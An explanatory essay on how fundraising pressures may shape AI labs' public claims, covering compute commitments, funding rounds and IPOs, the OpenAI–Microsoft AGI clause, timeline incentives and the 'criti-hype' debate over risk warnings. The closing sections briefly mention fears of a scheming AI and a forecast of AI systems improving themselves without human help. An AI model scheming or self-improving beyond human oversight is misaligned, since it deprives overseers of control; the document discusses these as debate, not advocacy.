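# How fundraising incentives shape AI labs' public capability claims

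## How AI labs raise money and whom they speak to

Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Building these models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have all sought very large sums from investors. The labs' executives often speak publicly about what the models can do, how soon much stronger ones will arrive and how dangerous they might be. These remarks can help or hurt a company's fundraising, so critics ask whether the need for money shapes what the executives say.

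### Why the labs need outside capital

A lab's largest expense is computing power, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. A lab uses compute both to answer customers' requests and to develop its next models, and development can cost far more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 80% of the two combined, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

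Data centres also take years to build, so a lab must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a business conference in December 2025 that a lab that orders too little loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand is weak.

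EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion by November 2026, most of them for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter that ended on that day. Four quarters like that one would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the year's obligations, which don't include salaries. Revenue grew by 1,300% in the first half of the year, so the next four quarters may well be better, but Anthropic needs revenue to grow if it is to cover these obligations from revenue alone.

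Anthropic has also committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it. Most of Anthropic's own customers pay by use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Kahn found that, as of June 2026, customers had contracted to pay Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future.

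OpenAI is still a private company and publishes no full accounts, so its figures come from leaks, investor presentations and outside estimates. It told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion. A July presentation put the bill at $856 billion and projected that OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, used the contracts that OpenAI and its partners have disclosed to reach a lower total of $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. The largest contracts are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they usually run for five to eight years. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) notes that the estimate assumes every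 contract goes ahead on schedule, so delays and cancellations could easily make it wrong. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

Google and Meta, by contrast, pay for most of their AI work out of their large advertising profits, although Google announced in 2026 that it planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Neither company would close its AI lab if investors lost interest in AI for a year, which makes them a useful comparison. If their executives make claims as bold as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the need for outside capital cannot be the whole explanation. Milder claims would be some evidence that this need encourages bold claims,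 but only limited evidence, because Google and Meta also have share prices to look after and compete for the same engineers and customers.

SpaceX falls in between. It earns revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet and also spends on them, so one can't assume that all the money it raises is for xAI. It also earns revenue from a rival lab, Anthropic, which buys compute from SpaceX's AI arm.

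### The forms the money takes

Young companies usually raise money in private rounds, in which a small number of funds, companies and rich individuals buy new shares at a negotiated price. That price implies a value for the whole company. AI labs raise money the same way, but in larger amounts. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI's March 2026 round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

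OpenAI's next attempt went less well. In September, investors offered to value the company at $1.2 trillion while OpenAI held out for $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). The two sides disagreed about how much OpenAI would earn in the 2030s, and anything that changes what investors expect of AI can change a price based on such forecasts. Some investors cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares, and OpenAI lowered its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early November it had secured about $11 billion, led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The round was still open on 1 December.

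A good deal of the money comes from the labs' own suppliers. The chip maker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its large customers, but in early 2026 settled for a $30 billion stake. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes the arrangement as circular financing, because Nvidia funds a company that then spends heavily on chips. Anthropic has also raised money from suppliers. Alongside its public share sale, it sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Google, one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and a direct competitor, is thus also a shareholder. Suppliers that invest in a lab have their own reason to want its forecasts believed, since the forecasts justify the lab's orders.

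The third source is the stock market. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on an exchange. In the United States, it must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the form is the prospectus, in which the company tells buyers about its business and risks.

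The labs had reached different points in this process by early December 2026:

- **Anthropic** is public. It filed a draft confidentially on 1 June and openly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, by the account of Anthropic (2026) itself.
- **SpaceX**, with xAI inside it, is public too. It listed in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion in all, a figure in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).
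- **OpenAI** is private. It once expected to list in 2026 and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).
- **Google** (through its parent company, Alphabet) and **Meta** have traded publicly for many years.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed and still had $131 billion in hand. The listing and the supplier placement together brought in another $117.6 billion before fees, about 13% of what the company has committed to pay. The phrase "need for capital" can mislead, because both OpenAI and Anthropic can meet their near-term expenses but need investors to keep believing, for years, in revenue that does not exist yet.

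### Who is listening

AI labs speak to several audiences. Investors want to know what the company will be worth, and customers want to know whether the product will do their work. The few thousand engineers whom every lab wants to hire care about pay, but also about whether the work matters and whether this lab will be the one to do it. Regulators and legislators listen for dangers and for reasons to intervene or not. The public hears all these messages as news about jobs, safety and the future.

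An AI lab's public claims can reach several audiences at once, because interviews, blog posts and social media are open to everyone. If a chief executive tells an interviewer that the company's model can now do the work of a junior programmer, an investor may expect revenue and a software firm may expect to save money. A student may worry that there will be no first job to apply for, and a senator concerned about unemployment may see a reason to hold a hearing.

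Private remarks also don't stay private for long. OpenAI prepared its July compute figures for investors, and the technology press had published them by September. The same people can also belong to more than one audience. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many of those buyers presumably also use Claude and vote.

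An SEC rule limits what a company can say when it announces a coming share sale, because the announcement reaches possible buyers, whomever else the company has in mind. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June, it followed this rule, using only a few sentences and adding that the notice was not an offer to sell shares. The prospectus is also open to different audiences, since pension funds, job applicants and Senate aides can all read it on the SEC's website. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic presents itself as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside those of shareholders.

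### What the labs claim

The public statements at issue are of three kinds, and they differ in how anyone could check them.

A *capability claim* is a statement about what a lab's system can do now. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with a PhD-level expert in any subject. Outsiders with access to the model can test such a claim within days, though they may disagree about what counts as passing.

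A *timeline claim* is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", meaning systems more able than Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, could arrive as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. Such a claim is hard to assess until the date comes, and a qualification like that one may make it hard to assess even then.

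A *risk warning* is a statement by a lab or its staff that the technology could cause serious harm. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings are the hardest claims to check, because if the harm never comes, the warning may have been wrong or people may have heeded it.

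Some remarks do not fit a single category. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI. This is literally a claim about present knowledge, but most readers will take it as a forecast.

*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Companies define it differently, so two executives who promise AGI by a certain year may be promising different things. OpenAI defines it in its charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Amodei prefers to avoid the term. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It matters to investors as well as to people who worry about safety, because the first lab to achieve it might stay ahead of its rivals. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of the business plan that Anthropic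 presented to shareholders.

*Hype* means claims that raise expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supports. A sincere person can therefore produce hype, and a claim that later comes true may still have been hype when it was made.

In economics, *cheap talk* is a statement that costs the speaker the same whether it is true or false. Most remarks in interviews are cheap talk. It can still be informative between people who want the same outcome, but the seller of a share wants a higher price than the buyer does. A *costly signal* is an act that costs a speaker more if their claim is false. A lab's promise to refund its customers whenever its model failed an advertised test would be a costly signal, because a lab with a poor model would expect to pay refunds far more often than a lab with a good one.

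Fundraising could lead to exaggerated claims whether or not the speakers believe them. A chief executive might knowingly exaggerate to close a funding round. Another might believe every word and run a large company because investors preferred to fund someone with those beliefs. Listeners who accept a mistaken claim are misled in both cases, but a law against lying to investors applies only to the first executive. Knowing that the second is sincere doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

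## The argument that the need for capital rewards early timelines

The argument that the need for capital rewards early timelines is stronger if it doesn't assume that anyone is lying, although critics often say that lab executives exaggerate to raise money. Investors, suppliers and job applicants respond better to people who expect powerful AI soon, so over time such people come to run the labs and give the interviews. The public then hears early dates from speakers who believe them, and would hear them even if the dates were wrong.

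### What an earlier date is worth

An investor values a future payment at less than its face amount because money invested today could earn a return in the meantime. If a payoff of V dollars has a probability p of arriving in t years, it is worth p × V ÷ (1 + r)^t today to an investor who wants a yearly return of r.

A 10% chance that a lab becomes worth $10 trillion is worth $1 trillion before discounting. An investor who wants a 20% annual return divides that by 1.2 for each year of waiting, which gives about $580 billion if the payoff is three years away and about $160 billion if it is ten. With the same odds and prize, the earlier date makes the lab worth 3.6 times as much. To get the three-year price with a ten-year forecast, the founder would have to persuade the investor that the chance of success was 36%.

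The size of the effect depends on the return the investor wants:

| Yearly return wanted | Payoff in 3 years | Payoff in 5 years | Payoff in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $750 billion | $620 billion | $390 billion |
| 20% | $580 billion | $400 billion | $160 billion |
| 30% | $460 billion | $270 billion | $70 billion |

Funds that back young companies want high returns, partly to make up for the many that fail. An investor who has already allowed for failure in the 10% should use a lower discount rate. This narrows the gap, but even at 10% a year the three-year lab is worth almost twice as much as the ten-year one.

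Waiting also costs money. If the lab in the example ran OpenAI's expected 2026 deficit of $45 billion every year until the payoff, the deficits would have a present value of about $95 billion over three years and $190 billion over ten, at the 20% discount rate. The lab would still be worth about $485 billion if the payoff were three years away, but would have a negative value if it were ten years away. A chief executive who sincerely expected to wait ten years could spend more slowly, but would then run a smaller lab than the best-known ones.

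Some companies have raised money on little more than this calculation. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and by March 2025 investors valued it at $30 billion even though it had no product. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites it as one case in which the promise of AGI is central to the pitch to investors.

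A forecast helps fundraising most when it is near enough that investors don't heavily discount the returns, but far enough away that the lab gets the money before anyone can check the forecast. That suggests a date roughly two to five years away. A forecast for next year is less useful because anyone can check it before the following funding round.

### Who ends up running the labs

Suppose a thousand able researchers disagree about when AGI will come, and their average guess is right. Those who expect it within five years have the most reason to found or join a lab, while those who expect it in forty years have more reason to stay at a university or work on something else. The average guess inside the labs will then be too early, even though no researcher has changed their mind or misstated a belief.

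Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI's future at Cambridge University, suggested in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies that put large resources into them.

Funding also selects for optimism. Founders who predict early timelines can justify higher share prices, so they raise more and build larger labs. The investors who set those prices are optimists too. It is hard to bet against a private company's shares, so investors who think the price is too high stay away, and those who remain set it. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX have listed, sceptics can short those companies' shares, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. They can't yet do this with OpenAI.

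Journalists then interview the heads of the largest labs. Audétat (2022) observes in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* that promises about both nanotechnology and AI circulate on a massive scale in the media. A forecaster favoured by founders, employees and investors thus reaches far more people than one who stayed in a university department.

A survey from early 2025 fits this account. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked nearly 500 researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Around the same time, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Selection would produce such a gap, but so would better information, since lab staff work with models months before outsiders see them. Selection also affects who stays in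 universities, because researchers who trusted scaling had good reason to leave for industry. We can't tell from the survey which group was closer to the truth, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

### Contracts that only growth can pay for

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". The companies' contracts for computing power show how strong this pressure can be.

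In October 2025, Microsoft announced a $250 billion contract to provide OpenAI with computing services (Microsoft, 2025). Spread over eight years, the contract would cost OpenAI about $31 billion a year. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from all its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

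If a chief executive came to doubt rapid progress after signing such contracts and said so, the suppliers building data centres to fill the orders might ask for payment in advance, and the investors whose money will pay for the data centres might offer less. A chief executive facing those risks can, without lying, look harder for signs of fast progress than for signs of slow progress.

Forecasts also influence contracts, since a lab that already expects rapid growth will sign large ones because of it. Such a contract is evidence that the lab believes its forecast, because a wrong forecast would hurt the lab much more once it has signed. That evidence is weaker than the sums suggest, because outside investors would bear much of the loss. Amodei has also said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario. If that is how Anthropic decides what to buy, its contracts depend less on his boldest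 forecasts than their size implies.

### Rivals and recruits

An investor who hears one lab promise AGI in three years and another in eight may conclude that the second lab is behind. The second lab may just be more careful, but the investor can't easily tell. Each lab therefore does better by announcing an earlier date, whatever its rivals say.

This pressure remains even when investors know that all labs exaggerate. Suppose investors add three years to every lab's forecast. A lab that expects AGI in six years then has to say "three" for them to believe six. If it honestly says "six", they assume nine, and its value in the earlier example, with a 10% chance of $10 trillion, falls from about $335 billion to $195 billion. The economist Jeremy Stein described a similar trap in 1989, in which managers inflate short-term earnings even though investors aren't fooled, because investors would undervalue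 a company that stopped.

Recruitment also rewards early timelines. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so the discounting example applies to an engineer's pay as well as to an investor's stake. Many researchers also want to be present when something historic happens, and a lab that expects it in twenty years appeals to them less. Recruits have less reason than investors to question the forecast, because an engineer who joins on the basis of a mistaken date still gets a well-paid job and useful experience, while an investor who makes the same mistake loses money.

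Google and Meta can pay for their AI work from advertising, so their forecasts help to separate the effect of needing outside capital from that of other pressures, such as rivalry and recruitment. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put human-level AI five to ten years away, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was saying that it could come as early as 2026. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, doubted that scaling language models would ever get there. Until then, the labs that needed investors had given the earlier dates. But in July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight". Meta needed no funding round that summer, but it was offering researchers enormous pay packages to leave its rivals, so rivalry and recruitment may be enough by themselves to produce early dates.

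### Promises that turn into obligations

Sociologists of technology studied this pattern decades before the current labs existed. Van Lente (1993) argues in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. Engineers say that a technology will be able to do something, a government or company pays them to develop it, and the promise becomes a target they must meet. Competitors hear of the target and start work on it for fear of missing out. Their interest makes the original promise look more credible, which attracts more money.

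Van Lente's examples include the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, in which Japan, Europe and the United States backed rival systems. Borup and Konrad (2004) took the same approach to nanotechnology and energy in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a technology has a market, because investment must continue before anyone has shown that the technology is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) drew this work together in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, arguing that expectations help to bring about the possible future they describe by attracting interest, investment and legitimacy.

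Beckert and Ergen argue in *Transcending History's Heavy Hand* that, in economic life generally, people can't calculate a truly uncertain future from known facts, so their expectations depend partly on what others around them expect. OpenAI's disagreement with investors about its revenue in the 2030s involved this kind of uncertainty, since no existing accounts could settle it.

If this theory is right, an early forecast can become more accurate because people believe it. A lab that raises money by promising AGI in five years can buy more computing power than one that promises it in fifteen, so it may get there sooner. But funding doesn't always make a forecast come true. Europe spent heavily on its own analogue standard for high-definition television and abandoned it in 1993, after American companies showed that a fully digital system would work.

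In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies this tradition to the AI labs. The paper distinguishes "deep hype" from ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product, produces a short rush to invest and then fades. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time in the future, so nobody can check the promise now and it need never disappoint. This kind of promise suits venture capital, which funds companies without profits in the hope of enormous growth. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital investors openly encourage founders to promise too much. Predicted dates that are near but vague create urgency while protecting the speaker from being proved wrong.

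Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that changes in the labs' timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition. The paper supports this with a list of forecasts by lab leaders, but doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. One forecast on the list doesn't fit the argument well. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, its co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and he still gave that date in 2023, nine years after Google bought the company.

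The theory is also hard to test, because it explains a near date as a way of creating urgency and a distant one as a way of avoiding blame. Several of the forecasts name a year, though, so people can check them. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible, relying on researchers who argued that current methods could not produce it. Progress since then has made that assumption much weaker. The account of how promises attract money could still hold without it, because true promises attract money too.

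### The AGI clause

For several years, a claim by OpenAI to have attained AGI would have affected its contract with Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", which implied that it would keep AGI for itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows that the wording changed several times. In 2023, OpenAI said publicly that the board of its non-profit parent would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. The six board members could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to whatever OpenAI built next.

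The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial test the year before. They would treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test depended on the ability to generate profits rather than on profits already earned, the two companies could still have disagreed about whether OpenAI had met it.

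Within weeks of that report, Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Readers of his blog would naturally have taken AGI to mean something like the charter's definition. The contract with Microsoft defined it differently, so the post could excite investors without affecting Microsoft's licence.

The companies weakened the clause in October 2025. Under the terms they both published (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, but could spread the payments over a longer period.

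The current terms date from 27 April 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI may now license the same technology to others. Both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

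While the clause lasted, declaring AGI would have benefited OpenAI but hurt Microsoft, its largest backer, on which it depended for money and computing power. OpenAI never invoked the clause. The need for capital therefore seems to have rewarded claims that AGI was coming soon much more than claims that it had arrived. The successive versions of the clause also show how a well-advised investor treats such claims. Microsoft first accepted the judgement of OpenAI's board, then obtained a test measured in dollars, then an outside panel, and finally terms under which AGI made no difference.

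Amazon may have signed something similar. According to OpenAI, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion when certain conditions were met. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that the conditions could include an AGI milestone. According to GeekWire's *Filings*, the contract that Amazon filed with the SEC listed two events that would oblige it to pay, a stock market listing and a milestone that the companies had blacked out. Altman said at the time that OpenAI was not making new deals that end when it reaches AGI, but that doesn't rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment.

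Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* reports that Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by 31 July. OpenAI had not gone public by then. *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026) describes the payment as early. Amazon could buy the shares whenever it liked, so the payment doesn't show whether OpenAI had reached the milestone or whether the milestone was related to AGI.

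### Whether investors are fooled

Large investors don't have to rely on interviews, because they can read a lab's private accounts, question its engineers and test its models. They also know that founders oversell. Amazon's conditions, Microsoft's renegotiations and Nvidia's decision to shrink its planned stake in OpenAI suggest that these investors carefully judge how much capability claims are worth.

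Investors with inside access can check what a model does now and how much customers pay for it, but nobody can check when AGI will arrive. Investors must therefore decide how much weight to give an executive's forecast. Suppose an executive would predict AGI within five years 90% of the time if that were true and 80% of the time if it were false. An investor who initially thought the five-year date was 30% likely should move only to about 33%. If all investors reasoned like this, bold forecasts would raise very little money. Labs might still make them, for the reason Stein gave.

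Labs also return to the same investors, so they have a reason to keep their promises modest. Anthropic listed only six months after its May 2026 round, and any fund that felt misled in May could have skipped the listing and told others why. This pressure works well for revenue forecasts, which investors can check every quarter, but less well for AGI forecasts, because one as hedged as Amodei's is hard to prove wrong. Investors may also forgive a missed date if revenue grows quickly.

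Another objection treats the investment as evidence for the forecasts. People with expertise and a great deal to lose have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the labs, and an outsider who knew nothing else should take AGI more seriously on learning this. That is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because a high price is compatible with many beliefs about timing. Suppose an investor buys OpenAI shares at its $1.25 trillion valuation, hoping for the $10 trillion payoff of the earlier example and again requiring an expected return of 20% a year. The price makes sense if the probability of the payoff is about 22% and it is three years away, or about 77% and it is ten years away. The investor could also expect a good return from ordinary software sales with no AGI at all.

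Using the price investors paid as evidence for a lab's forecast may also count the same opinion twice. If investors paid a high price because the lab's leaders told them that AGI was near, the price adds no evidence beyond the leaders' forecast. It supports the forecast only to the extent that investors reached their view independently, through their own tests or experience as customers. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Microsoft can run such tests better than most investors, but they also profit from the labs' orders.

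### What the sceptics sell

People who doubt early timelines often have money at stake too. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed AGI milestones and said that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10 percent". He may well have been right, but Microsoft's contract at the time gave him a reason to set a demanding standard, because Microsoft stood to lose its licence if OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft also had an interest on the other side, a stake in OpenAI that it valued at about $135 billion that October. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since begun to build its own frontier models, which makes it a direct competitor.

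Chip sellers have mixed interests. Forecasts of rapid progress help Nvidia sell chips, but the belief that advanced AI will decide which country is strongest has helped to justify American limits on selling them to China. Amodei publicly supported those limits, and in June 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

Companies that don't train the largest models gain if no single lab pulls far ahead. One is Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download. Its chief science officer, Thomas Wolf, argued in 2025 that current tests reward AI systems for being obedient students and give little evidence of whether they could challenge what they have learned, as a great scientist would. Hugging Face would benefit if customers believed this, but the argument should be judged on its merits, as should Hassabis's and Altman's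 forecasts. University researchers have no shares to sell, though they compete with the labs for staff, grants and public attention.

The selection that fills the labs with optimists also produces committed sceptics. A researcher who thinks large language models (LLMs) are a dead end has little reason to stay at a company betting on them, and may start another company instead. LeCun told reporters in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". He has since left Meta to found a start-up developing a different kind of system, and now raises money from investors who have to believe that the leading labs' method will fall short.

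## The argument that risk warnings are advertising

Many critics think AI labs help sell their products by warning that those products might kill everyone. This motive would be less obvious than that of people selling alternatives to large language models, who have a clear reason to play down what the models can do. Critics often call the labs' warnings *criti-hype*, a word that Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined for people who had no technology to sell.

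### What Vinsel was complaining about

Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in "You're Doing It Wrong", a February 2021 essay on Medium, and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He criticised Shoshana Zuboff, among others, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) argues that Google and Facebook collect data about people to predict and steer their behaviour. He also criticised Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who made a similar case in the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma*.

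Vinsel complained that these critics had believed the salespeople. Advertising companies told their clients that they could change what people buy and think, and the critics repeated this as an accusation without asking how well targeted advertising works. He thought this spread the companies' message among people who would have distrusted an advertisement, and took up effort that scholars could have put into studying harms people already suffer. His 2024 essay, as summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, returns to that neglect by criticising academics who deplore the injustices of technology but study the newest inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet.

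Other writers made the same argument about Facebook. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's point that alarm over online disinformation supported Facebook's sales pitch, since a platform that can swing a referendum can presumably also sell products. According to Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, the writer Cory Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps describing to investors. In all these cases, outsiders gave the warning and the company got free publicity.

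### When the seller gives the warning

Commentators soon applied the word to AI companies. Vice's technology podcast devoted an episode to Vinsel's essay, and its introduction suggested that people who say AI could ruin us all are often selling something. In 2023 Brian Merchant argued in the *Los Angeles Times* that OpenAI gains most when everyone believes its product can remake or destroy the world. He wrote that the company sells "the fearsome power" its service promises.

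A new round of criticism began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applied Vinsel's word to both of them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Zuboff, now an accuser herself, among those who call the story of an imminent AI takeover self-serving.

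Vinsel accused his targets of credulity, a charge that doesn't fit a lab. Zuboff depended on what the advertising companies said about their systems, whereas Anthropic's staff test their own models before outsiders see them. Their warnings are better informed than an outside critic's, but many of the staff own shares that rise in value if listeners are impressed. Critics of the labs therefore have to argue either that the staff exaggerate on purpose or that the warnings work as advertising whatever the staff intend, and most now argue the latter. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that doomsday talk is part of the sale, "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

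Unlike an outside critic, a lab can also act on its own warning. Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* reports that Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, coined the phrase for companies that solemnly describe the harm their models will do while behaving as if helpless to prevent it. Seymour's explanation is that "the risk is the justification". If careful people don't build the technology, the reasoning goes, careless people will. This kind of fear was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. The same reasoning makes the danger a reason to invest, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters that the right company builds it first, and that company needs capital.

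Coxon's case is harder to explain as advertising. A former employee may still own shares, but resigning in protest would be an unlikely way to try to raise their price.

Calling a warning criti-hype also assumes that it is exaggerated, which is the question in dispute. A warning that the evidence supports isn't criti-hype, even if it helps sales. Seymour does try to show that the warnings are exaggerated. He argues that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals than a thermostat, and that people who fear a scheming AI mistake a regular pattern in its output for a cause inside the machine. But a chess program can beat people without having desires. How dangerous a system is depends on what it does when connected to a computer, a bank account or a laboratory, and that has to be tested. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026), published a day after Seymour's essay,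 Leigh Phillips objected to the Left's habit of dismissing the alarm as criti-hype.

Critics who call the warnings advertising make at least three different claims: that the warnings make the product look powerful, that they distract from harms AI already causes, and that they invite rules that keep competitors out. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

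### Selling power

The claim about power has three steps: people who hear that a technology could end civilisation conclude that it must be extremely powerful, investors and customers pay more for powerful technology, and the company gains more from this than it loses by frightening people. Serazio's version is that a system able to wipe out civilisation can surely deal with your email. He adds that companies with such high valuations have to be selling something equally extraordinary.

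Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that disaster stories advertise AI labs, particularly to investors, and also win press coverage. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses the labs' warnings alongside their record fundraising. It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thinks it more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone will be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it will do so without help. An investor could read this warning as a description of an extremely valuable product. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both believe it is immensely powerful, and that both make today's flawed products look better than they are.

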